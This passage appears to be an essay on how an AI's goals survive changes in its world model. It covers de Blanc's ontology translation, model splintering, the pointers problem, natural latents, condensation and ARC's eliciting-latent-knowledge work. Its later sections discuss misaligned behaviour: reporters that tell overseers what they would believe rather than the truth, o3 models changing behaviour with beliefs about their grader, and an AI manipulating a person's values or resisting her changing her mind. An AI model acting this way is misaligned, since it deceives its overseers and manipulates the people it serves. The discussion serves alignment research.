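De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and applying the old utility function to the translation. He works this out for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to its next state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action $x$, the columns of a matrix $T^x$ give the probabilities of the next state from each starting state. Another matrix, $A$, gives the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

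The translation is a matrix $\phi$ with one column for each new state. The column spreads a probability of 1 over the old states that the new state might correspond to. If the row vector $u_0$ lists the old utilities, the new utilities are

$$u_1 = u_0\,\phi$$

so each new state gets the average utility of the old states it translates into.

De Blanc wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have the same structure, $\phi$ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so. He therefore searches for $\phi$ together with a rough inverse, $\phi^{-1}$, so that each model can simulate the other. When the old model simulates the new one, $\phi$ translates a state of the new model into the old model, the old model predicts the result of action $x$, and $\phi^{-1}$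 translates that result back. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings.

He measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log(P_i/Q_i)$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to outcomes that $P$ makes likely. For matrices he adds up the divergences of the columns. The search then minimizes

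$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\|\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_1\|A_0\phi)+D(A_0\|A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The last two terms follow de Blanc's verbal description because his printed formula multiplies matrices with incompatible sizes. It has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ in place of $A_0\phi$, and a similar extra factor in the final term.

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and stays in place if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In $T_0^R$, the old model's matrix for moving right, each column corresponds to the agent's current cell and has a single 1 in the row for its next cell. The 1 is in row 2 for cell 1, row 3 for cell 2, and row 4 for cells 3 and 4, since the wall stops the agent in cell 4. $A_0$ has one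 row for each of the three observations, and the two inner cells share the middle row.

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The new matrices follow the same pattern with one more inner cell. De Blanc's program started from random values and improved them by small steps. In the best result of ten runs, $\phi$ translates the new cells into the old ones with these probabilities:

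| $\phi$ | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rough inverse translates the old cells into the new ones:

| $\phi^{-1}$ | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
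| New cell 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New cell 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one. The new second cell maps to the old second cell, the new fourth cell maps to the old third, and the new middle cell is split almost evenly between the old second and third cells.

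The four-cell model can't simulate the five-cell one exactly. In the new corridor, a step right from the second cell leads to the third. To simulate this step with the old model, we translate the new second cell into the old second cell, step right to the old third cell, and translate back with $\phi^{-1}$. This gives the new fourth cell with probability 0.715 and the new third cell with probability only 0.283. This one column adds $-\log 0.283 \approx 1.26$ to the total mismatch.

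De Blanc's agent has old utilities of $(0,0,0,1)$, meaning it wants to stand at the right end. Multiplying these by $\phi$ gives $(0,0,0,0,1)$, so it still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

If the goal had been the third cell, the old utilities would have been $(0,0,1,0)$ and the new ones would be the third row of $\phi$. The middle cell then has utility 0.496 and the fourth cell has utility 1. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right end" described the same cell, so the owner had no need to say which she meant. In the new one they come apart:

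| Version of the goal | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Blanc's translation | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Third from the left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Next to the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent will go to the fourth cell if it can. If its owner counted from the left, it will end up one cell away from where she wanted it.

The 0.496 is also odd because an agent in the middle cell values being there about as much as a coin toss between success and failure, even when it knows exactly where it is. It would rather stay in the middle than follow a plan that reaches the fourth cell 40% of the time and otherwise overshoots to the right end. This trade-off comes entirely from the translation, and nobody specified it.

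The right end carries over so well because the agent can see it. Any $\phi$ that sends ends to ends and inner cells to inner cells reproduces the sensor readings perfectly, so the readings don't determine how to divide three inner cells between two. De Blanc observes that $\phi^{-1}\phi$ is close to the identity matrix, meaning that translating into the old model and back nearly recovers the starting point. This holds for the ends, but a round trip from the middle cell returns there with probability 0.276, less than the probability of ending in either neighbouring cell (0.360 and 0.355).

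De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and lists several limits. It requires too much computation for large ontologies. It assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change, that both models use time steps of the same length, and that neither model is continuous. The search also found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves, and different optima could give the agent different goals. The criterion also ignores the utility function. It minimizes the total mismatch over all states, so a translation can score well overall and still be poor for the one state the owner cares about.

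In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was premature. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. De Blanc gives no argument for this choice in the paper, and another measure might have divided the middle cell differently.

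### When one concept becomes two

The third cell is a small case of what Armstrong, in *Generalised models*, calls model splintering. An agent moves from one imperfect model to another, and a goal that was clear in the first becomes ambiguous or undefined in the second. His definition resembles de Blanc's translation. A map $q$ takes new situations back to old ones, and a new reward function $R^*$ is a legitimate successor to the old $R$ if

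$$R^*(e)=R(q(e))$$

for every new situation $e$ that has an old counterpart. But some new situations have none, and there the equation doesn't restrict $R^*$ at all. The reward function splinters if no simply defined successor exists, or if several exist and disagree. Without the restriction to simple functions, every reward would splinter, since one can always invent a successor that makes an arbitrary exception for a single object. Armstrong offers no exact measure of simplicity, so some judgement remains.

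An agent's concept of the diamond in the vault can splinter in this way. Suppose the agent has a single variable for the diamond. It then learns the photograph trick, and its new model has one variable for the diamond and another for the picture. The two variables agreed in every old situation, so a reward for either is a legitimate successor to the old one, but only a reward for the picture favours PHOTO.

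Armstrong suggests that when an agent's reward splinters, it should ask people for guidance or act conservatively. The most cautious rule gives each outcome the lowest score that any successor gives it. In the vault, only outcomes with both the stone and the picture then count, so GUARD scores 0.9, PHOTO scores 0.5, and the agent guards the diamond. The rule fails in the corridor because "third from the left" and "next to the right end" never pick out the same cell. Every cell scores 0, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere and would have to ask. An agent with de Blanc's translation might never ask, because $\phi$ always gives it a number, although a column split as evenly as the third would be a sensible signal to stop and check.

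### Utilities that change with the ontology

Another option is to make the utility function conditional on the ontology. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* imagines that Alice, whose utility function takes three-dimensional states as input, discovers that the world has four dimensions. She might conclude that her utility is now infinite because a four-dimensional state contains infinitely many three-dimensional ones, but this assumes that utilities add up across the fourth dimension, and her function isn't defined over four-dimensional states. If her utilities were conditional on the world having three dimensions, the discovery would instead lead her to consider what she should value now. The essay describes such agents as resistant to ontological crises because they switch to a different utility function when their assumptions fail. However, someone still has to supply that function, and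 doing so for an ontology nobody has foreseen is as hard as the original problem.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give a formal account of part of that reflection. Their example is an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. At first each sees only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection they notice that there are different ways to divide it, and that giving the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind suits both. In the formal version, an agent splits a coarse act $A$ into two finer ones with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, where $q$ is the probability of the first given $A$. Before the split, its utilities must satisfy

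$$U_0(A)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2\,]$$

so it can't expect reflection to make $A$ look better or worse on average. Reflection can still pay. Suppose the agent values $A$ at 0.5 and expects to find two equally likely versions of it, worth 0.8 and 0.2, without yet knowing which is which. The average stays at 0.5, but once the agent can tell them apart it can choose the one worth 0.8. London and Mohseni prove that under broad conditions refining one's values before acting has strictly positive expected utility.

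De Blanc's translation is stricter when the new model only splits old states. Each new state then belongs to exactly one old state and inherits its utility, so the agent could never develop a preference between ways of dividing the orange. London and Mohseni allow the parts to differ in value, but their condition doesn't determine which part is worth more. It also applies only where the old concept is still the sum of its parts in the new model. The corridor's middle cell, however, belongs half to each of two old cells, and a quantum ontology may contain nothing that adds up to a classical atom.

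Reinforcement learning has a problem that looks similar. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that reaches a state it didn't know existed, for which its table of estimated values has no entry. The agent first values the new state at the average of the known ones (4, if those are worth 2, 4 and 6), then corrects the estimate with experience. They prove that its average loss per episode, compared with the best possible policy, shrinks towards zero. The proof relies on an assumption they call the homeland condition, that unknown states are very likely worth no more than the known average. This problem is easier than de Blanc's, because the environment keeps sending rewards in the new state, and these will correct a bad first guess. In an ontological crisis, the agent has lost the rule for valuing states, and no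 later reward will supply it.

### An agent that never changes its ontology

A reader of an earlier list by Armstrong of the ways these crises can go wrong objected that agents of the usual theoretical kind never have them. Such an agent begins with a prior, which gives a probability for each hypothesis about the world, and a utility function stated in the same ontology. Evidence only moves probability between hypotheses that were there from the start. If the world turns out to be strange, the agent either grows more and more confused or finds some elaborate explanation in its original terms. Its utility function still applies in both cases.

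This confusion can arise when an agent whose prior contains only the four-cell model starts at the left end of the five-cell corridor and takes three steps to the right. It is certain that it will see the right end, but it sees neither end. Its model gave this observation a probability of zero, so updating by Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. Its utility function is still defined over four cells, but the agent has no updated probabilities with which to calculate expected utility.

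A prior that leaves possibilities out can distort decisions well before that point. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) notes that abstract theory offers no guidance on specifying the set of possible states, and that too small a set makes some actions look dominated when they aren't. (An action is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in some.) If none of the vault agent's states include a fake diamond, checking the stone by hand takes effort and helps in none of them, so the agent will never check.

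*Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses a thought experiment to ask how to specify an agent with unlimited computing power that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is the example because it seems to have a precise definition: carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Ordinary AIXI can't have this goal because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict sensor readings, and there is no general way to find carbon inside them. A variant called AIXI-atomic considers only universes made of classical atoms, so counting the carbon atoms bound to four others works in every hypothesis.

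Suppose AIXI-atomic runs in the real universe and sees the results of quantum experiments. According to Arbital, the simplest atomic hypothesis that fits them is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what appears on the agent's webcam. The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. Its actions are hard to predict, but we have no reason to expect it to make diamonds in the real universe. It behaves exactly like an agent that believes in quantum universes and gives all of them the same utility.

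So the objection is correct that the utility function stays defined, but the goal passes only the first test, because the designers don't get their diamonds. The objection also assumes an agent whose prior covers every way the world might turn out to be. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, Bayesian updating requires the agent to start out large enough to hold such a prior, and an embedded agent is smaller than its world. It will have to add hypotheses it didn't begin with, possibly in new terms, which puts it in the position de Blanc describes.

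### Finding the diamond again

Intuitively, a diamond maximizer that learns nuclear physics should identify carbon atoms as nuclei with six protons and count those from then on. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it, although de Blanc's $\phi$ is arguably one for small finite models. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to avoid the need for rebinding by defining utility over which programs run. Writing today's physics into the agent would only postpone the problem, since physicists may yet find something beneath quantum fields. A realistic agent would probably need rebinding long before that happened, because it would think about wings when designing an aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry, and it could lose track of its goal by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

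Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that an agent that discovers X consists of Y should, by default, value Y as it valued X. For example, people who care about warmth for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because physics contains no basic quantity of warmth, or they could accept that warmth is real, consists of moving particles, and matters as much as before. The article recommends the second response but concedes that logic doesn't require it. An agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent and would have no wish to change back. Designers who want their agent to follow the default rule will therefore have to build it in.

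The rule works best when X has a single successor. If people had valued the heat of fireplaces and the heat of chilli peppers as one thing, they would have to decide whether both still mattered after learning that they were different. Similarly, a diamond maximizer that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and the old definition did not mention neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person after learning which parts of a human mind it has and which it lacks. Answering either question extends the original goal, so using a purely structural procedure like de Blanc's would mean making a value judgement on the owner's behalf.

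Sometimes X doesn't exist at all. People who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric might have concluded that they valued the fluid. Once physicists abandoned caloric, these people would have done better to start again from the feeling about warmth that had led them to the theory than to look for the nearest existing thing, perhaps electricity. A machine whose utility function refers to caloric has no earlier feeling to return to. The reasons for its goal are in its designers' minds, and it can recover them only by consulting the designers or some record of what they wanted.

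Asking the designers can run into the same problem. If the agent's instructions define its programmers as things made of carbon atoms and it now finds only quantum fields, it has to work out where its programmers are before it can ask them. A commenter on Arbital's article replies that no sensible design would define people that way, because an agent would learn what a programmer is from experience, and whatever method it used the first time should work again under the new physics. The commenter concludes that the difficulty comes largely from the diamond example, which leads people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it.

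This is a good reply to any design that relies on a hand-written ontology, and the article's own suggestions partly accept it. The designers first restrict the agent to hypotheses whose parts people can identify, such as networks of causes and effects. They then write a program that searches the agent's current model for the diamonds and runs again each time the model changes. It could look for a structure, such as things that bond to four others of the same kind, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Hibbard's specification, which the agent matches to a variable in its learned model, could serve the same purpose. But running the search again only repeats whatever it got right or wrong the first time. In the vault, after PHOTO, a photograph causes the picture of a diamond, so a search for the picture's cause would find the photograph.

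## Pointing the goal at what a person means

When the owner of the vault asks for her diamond to stay where it is, "diamond" refers to something in her own model of the world. She has never seen its carbon atoms and has to infer them, and once she leaves the building she has to infer the stone too. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that nearly everything people value is like this, because their values take as inputs the latent variables in their own models. Wentworth gives the name "pointers problem" to the task of working out what those variables refer to in the world, or in the model of an agent that serves these values.

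People care about the true values of their latent variables, not their own estimates of them. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago wants the friend to be living happily, and a forged letter saying so would not give him what he wants, even if he never learned it was forged. This suggests his values take the state of the world as input. But they can't take a complete physical state, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields, and some of the things people value may not exist. Wentworth describes a person who wants ghosts to be happy in fact, not just in her opinion. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an agent should do for her.

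### Maximizing a utility that nobody evaluates

Wentworth works with an idealized person whose model is a network of variables $X$, with arrows from causes to effects. She observes only a few of the variables. She chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,u(X)\mid do(A=a)\,]$$

where $do(A=a)$ means that she sets her action to $a$ and lets the model work out the effects. Wentworth gives her a full Cartesian boundary, so none of the difficulty comes from her being part of the world. Her model describes far more than she could ever calculate. It stores rules for generating variables and works out a variable only when some question requires it, much as a computer can store an endless list as a short rule.

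She therefore never computes $u$, and she doesn't need to. In a comment on a later essay by Abram Demski, Wentworth considers a utility that is a sum over many parts of the world, $u(X)=\sum_i f(X_i)$, and a decision that affects only $X_3$. When she compares actions $a$ and $b$, all the other terms cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid do(a)]-\mathbb{E}[u\mid do(b)]=\mathbb{E}[f(X_3)\mid do(a)]-\mathbb{E}[f(X_3)\mid do(b)]$$

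If $X_3$ is a neighbour's health and the two actions give its term expected values of 0.7 and 0.4, the first action is better by 0.3, provided the other terms have the same expected values under both actions. A person may value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai, but she never has to think about him because nothing she does affects him in a way she can predict.

An agent can thus optimize a preference it could not evaluate, so the first test is easier to pass than it looked. The shortcut works because most human actions change very little. An AI that redesigns a country's power grid changes millions of terms, and the person it works for can no longer follow the comparison. Wentworth concludes that people need help comparing actions whose effects differ in complicated ways.

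### Why asking for rankings fails

An AI could try to learn $u$ by showing the person pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. Suppose one of those worlds contains a genocide in a country she seldom hears about. Unless the AI already knows that this matters, it won't point out the genocide, and she will rank that world about as high as a peaceful one. If she notices mass graves in a few worlds, mostly in pictures of news broadcasts, and ranks those worlds low, the AI may conclude that she objects only to genocides that are reported in the news.

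Her rankings reflect $\mathbb{E}[u\mid\text{pictures}]$, her estimate of her utility given what she saw. An AI that maximizes this estimate will look for worlds that look good to her in pictures. This is the same problem as the delusion box, except that the misleading input reaches the person's eyes instead of the agent's sensors.

The AI could instead describe the actions open to it and have her rank those. She would then be judging expected utility under her own model, without any pictures to mislead her. This would work if she had unlimited computing power and an accurate model, and knew where the AI's actions fitted into it. In practice she can't trace all the effects of an action, and her model will get some of them wrong. Some actions may have no place in her model, just as people in the Middle Ages could not have ranked plans for genetic engineering. It is also hard to say what would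 make her model accurate. People check their models against what they see, but here the model has to be right about latent variables, including any that correspond to nothing in the world.

Watching what she does is no better, because her choices never affect the stranger in Mumbai, so his term cancels out of every comparison she makes. She would behave the same way whether she wished him well, wished him harm or didn't care. Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) adds that the theorems that derive a utility function from choices need far more choices than anyone makes. Savage's theorem needs preferences over every function from states to outcomes. With ten states and ten outcomes there are ten billion such functions, and many describe situations that could never arise. Demski also cites Armstrong's result that favouring simple explanations of someone's behaviour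 isn't enough to identify her utility function, because a simple explanation can reverse its sign. Armstrong proposes building in some of the assumptions that people use to infer each other's wishes.

### Whose model the agent should use

Even if the AI knew the person's utility function exactly, it would still have to choose a model to apply that function to. If it uses her model, it inherits her bad predictions. If it uses its own, the variables in her utility function may not be defined there.

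Demski illustrates this with depression. People speak of it as a single hidden condition that causes the symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. In the example, people want to be rid of depression but can only ever think of it as one thing, while their AI understands all the linked problems and has no single variable for depression. The AI would waste its knowledge if it adopted their model. It would be worse if the AI tried to convince them that depression had been cured.

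Wentworth proposes looking for the most faithful translation between the two models, as de Blanc's map does for one agent's old and new models. Demski thinks this is nearly right, but that even the best translation may be a bad one, in which case the agent should fail gracefully instead of using it. He proposes that the AI maximize people's values using models that those people believe track what they care about. This means they expect the AI's estimate of a variable to correlate with its true value. If it only had to correlate with their own estimate, the AI could succeed by fooling them. People can still defer to the AI under this condition, just as a patient may trust an eminent psychiatrist to judge how depressed he is better than he can himself.

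The proposal puts the goal in the right form, but it relies on people to judge whether one thing tracks another. An owner who has never heard of the photograph trick may believe that a camera tracks her diamond.

One of several published reviews of Wentworth's essay called its question important but not very new, since de Blanc had asked nearly the same thing about a single agent. The review's main objection was that Wentworth gives the person a fixed model, whereas people learn. If she has a prior over many models, finding out that one of them is wrong needn't leave her values undefined, as long as her utility function covers every model in the prior. The reviewer suggested defining utility on a core model that leaves most details open and mapping each detailed hypothesis back to that core. The hard part is then choosing the core, which never changes and so has to suit every world the person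 might turn out to live in.

Demski argued in reply to Wentworth that the AI should take over the person's prior along with her utility function. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, the person has no reason to trust its plans, even if it has her exact utility function. If she does trust its evidence, an AI that started from her prior would reach the same conclusions. Other readers disliked the idea because human beliefs are unreliable, but Demski means the prior that people would endorse on reflection, not the one they act on. The reviewer asked how the AI could do better than the person if it shares her prior and she already acts well by it. The suggested answer is that the AI can make observations, take actions and run computations that she can't.

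A simpler objection is that a capable AI will know what people mean by their words, so it will find the right variables. Language models have made this objection much stronger than it was in 2020. Wentworth replied that an AI trained to get a person to press a button might know exactly what she meant by "a fusion generator" and still give her a design with side effects she would notice only after pressing it. Wentworth's *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) adds that a system that keeps track of "quoted human concepts" must also connect its own goals to the same structure. Language may help an AI locate a concept, but the AI also has to pursue what the concept refers to, and its version of the concept has to match the person's in the details that matter to her.

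### Natural latents

A translation between two models may not exist. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one must exist for two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The agents assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe there, but they may explain it with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$.

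Each latent variable must account for everything that the two parts have in common. Once an agent knows its value, $X_1$ carries no further information about $X_2$:

$$P[X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda]=P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\;P[X_2\mid\Lambda]$$

Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. Alice's latent is redundant if she could work out its value from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to measure it and, given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant chunks are nearly independent.

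The theorem states that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The proof is short in the exact case. If Alice's latent is natural, it equals some function $f_1(X_1)$ and also some function $f_2(X_2)$. Given the value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. For the other direction, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice's guarantee has to hold for both choices, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ must each determine her latent on their own.

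The result also survives small errors. If $\varepsilon_{med}$ measures how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation and $\varepsilon_{red}$ is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing one of the two parts, then

$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\le\varepsilon_{med}+2\,\varepsilon_{red}$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose the vault has a scale as well as a camera, the diamond is there half the time, and each instrument is right 99% of the time, with independent errors. The owner's variable "diamond in the vault" then mediates exactly. Either reading leaves $-0.01\log_2 0.01-0.99\log_2 0.99\approx 0.081$ bits of uncertainty about it. If the machine's latent also mediates exactly, the machine's latent leaves at most 0.16 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing. The machine has enough information to tell the owner whether the diamond is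 there and be wrong at most about 8% of the time, even if it has no variable that she would recognize as a diamond.

The machine's variables can be translated into hers, which is the direction she needs, but hers can't necessarily be translated into the machine's. In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then does the same again. The two medians nearly always agree, and knowing either batch leaves at most about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. By the theorem, the coin's bias determines that median to within about 0.12 bits, but the median is only heads or tails, so it does not determine the bias.

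The guarantee covers only the circumstances in which both agents make the same predictions. Under PHOTO the camera shows a diamond whatever happens, so its image leaves a full bit of uncertainty about a stone that is there half the time. "Diamond in the vault" is no longer a natural latent over the camera and the scale, because the two readings have nothing in common that needs explaining. A machine could predict both without a variable for the stone. The owner could restore the guarantee by replacing the camera with an X-ray machine, which the photograph wouldn't affect, but she would have to know about the trick. The theorem assumes that someone has already chosen suitable observables.

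Many sets of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts are independent given some quantity that can be determined exactly from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell think useful approximate natural latents are common, and they point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations. Even where natural latents exist, the agents have to learn which words refer to which latents.

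This evidence is strongest for concepts like trees and dogs. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by a researcher learning the theory, complains that its standard examples are gases, dogs, teacups and biased coins, although people usually want it for things like friendship, loyalty and goodness. The essay proposes a set of concepts to work through in detail, from balls and oranges to a particular dog called Fido, monogamy and consciousness, but doesn't yet report any results. Its commenters raise two cases that look hard for the theory. Chairs may have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them, which is a fact about their use. And when people call something dishonest, they are partly condemning it, so an AI could know everything about a wartime ambush and still not know whether to call it dishonest.

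### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by several parts of the world, but a whole model contains many concepts, some broader than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation describes how to organize them all. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text fetched. Differential equations should therefore have their own notebook, tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, because otherwise the clerk would fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Ordinary compression minimizes only the total length of the text and can produce one unreadable block, whereas condensation favors splitting the information up by subject.

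In the probabilistic version, latent variables replace the notebooks and entropy, measured in bits, replaces the length of the text. Kirchner (2026) gives a small example in *Elementary condensation*. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two equally likely words from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". One option is to store each word whole, at 2 bits each. Another is to store the topic once for all three words (1 bit) and each word's remaining choice separately (1 bit each). A third option stores the topic once for words 2 and 3 only, so word 1 must be stored whole.

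| Bits fetched for a question about | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored whole | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic shared by all three | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the second option achieves the minimum for every question, which makes it a perfect condensation. Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same data must approximately correspond. Two schemes may divide the same information differently between broader and narrower concepts, so single concepts don't always match. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) gives the example of a random walk summarized by its position at one chosen time, then at a time within each half, and so on. Two people who choose different times will share no variables, but each can work out most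 of the other's broad variables from a few of her own.

If the vault's owner and the machine both organized the same questions well, her concept of the diamond would correspond to one or a few of the machine's variables. This requires that they have the same questions to answer and that a good condensation exists. Demski points out that sometimes not even an approximately perfect one exists, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. Eisenstat's example of an almost perfect condensation uses observations made from rolls of biased dice. He wants less artificial examples, but sees reasons to doubt that ordinary visual scenes will qualify.

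Kirchner ran the first experiments with the score, using small language models. He compared ways of extracting concepts from a model's internal activity, including a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, and principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation. The artificial data contained seven hidden yes-or-no concepts, each true 15% of the time. The autoencoder did better than the other methods, getting 86% of the way to the best possible score. It did best when each feature was active 15% of the time, although it was not given the true rate. It also did better than the other methods on 50,000 openings of children's stories, but by a smaller margin.

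Principal component analysis clearly did best when GPT-2 small had to recognize a repeated word. The shared concept was a choice among 50 words, and the autoencoder split it into separate detectors for single words. On random stretches of web text, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of storing each word. Kirchner's experiments therefore show that the score can rank methods sensibly. They don't test whether two good condensations agree, and a translation between a person and a machine would need that agreement.

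### Training a reporter

Even if these theorems guarantee that a translation exists, someone still has to find it. The natural way with a neural network is to train it to answer questions. ARC posed this in 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the vault example, a network called the reporter reads the internal state of the system that predicts the camera footage and answers questions such as "is the diamond there?" People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer.

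*Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's contest announcement, treats the predictor and the human as two networks of variables and describes two ways to translate from the first to the second. A direct translator matches the variables themselves, so it reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. A human simulator translates only the observations and then works out what a person who saw them would believe.

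Suppose the owner labels 10,000 recordings in which the footage makes the answer clear. Both reporters get every one right. They disagree after PHOTO, when the stone has gone and the picture is in place. The translator answers no, but the simulator answers yes because that is what the owner would think. She can't label such cases correctly unless she has some other way of finding out what happened. If tricks fooled her in 50 of the 10,000 cases, the simulator would reproduce her mistakes and score 100%, while the translator would score only 99.5%, and more data of the same kind will not fix this.

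ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. Two worlds can produce identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one, and in the other thieves have taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, while a direct translator can tell them apart. Rewarding this sensitivity rules out a pure simulator, but a reporter could be sensitive to the hidden state without being truthful, for instance by changing its answer with the temperature inside the vault.

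Language models often contain information that their answers leave out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work showing that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find, without labelled data, directions in a model's internal activity that track truth. The paper proposes training a model under many standards of oversight, from poor to good, while telling it which standard applies, and then telling it in deployment to act as it would for an ideal evaluator.

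This could draw out knowledge that ordinary training leaves unused, but it relies on the model generalising correctly from the evaluators in training to an ideal one. Training includes only evaluators that someone could provide, so the model might take "ideal evaluator" to mean a sharper person with better cameras, who could still miss a trick that nobody has caught yet. The o3 snapshots that changed their behaviour along with their beliefs about the grader show that human simulators are more than a theoretical worry.

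### When the concept refers to nothing

All these procedures require that what a person means corresponds to something real. Suppose a person wants ghosts to be happy. A natural latent must leave traces in two parts of the world, and ghosts leave none, so there would be no natural latent to find. A direct translator would also have nothing about ghosts to translate.

Some readers of Wentworth's essay saw no difficulty here, since ghosts that don't exist can't be unhappy. Demski made the example harder. Suppose a woman is honest, works hard and doesn't murder her relatives because she wants to please the ghosts of her ancestors. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she might keep these values and drop the explanation. She might give up everything she had justified by ghosts and keep only simple pleasures such as dancing. Or she might try to work out which of her values she would have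 come to anyway. An AI might predict which she would do, but that wouldn't settle what it should do for her, because she doesn't now trust herself to react well to the news.

One commenter doubted that many people are like this, since someone who stops believing in ghosts will usually keep protecting her family, because that value never depended on ghosts. Another suggested that the problem arises even with small things. A person who lights incense for the ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because she likes the smell, and whether an AI should keep buying incense for her depends on how much each reason counts.

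In such cases the AI could know everything about the world and the person's current utility function and still lack a rule for extending that function to a world without ghosts. Demski holds that the rule has to come from the person's own preferences, including her preferences about how to revise her values. People have often had to give up things they valued that turned out not to exist, and he wants AI to learn which ways of giving them up people endorse. Wentworth is more optimistic about a general method for matching variables between models. He expects it to work in most cases and report an error in the rest, but agrees that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors.

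If the person decides, the AI has a reason to influence her decision. Dewey's agent can't expect to gain by choosing its evidence about a fixed goal, but an AI that learns a person's values can also change them. It might persuade the believer that ghosts never mattered to her, which would make her much easier to satisfy. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading. One response is to have the AI serve the values she has at each moment, so that it gains nothing from changing her later ones, though its goal will then shift whenever her values do. It could instead serve the values she had when she switched it on, but it might then resist her if she changed her mind.

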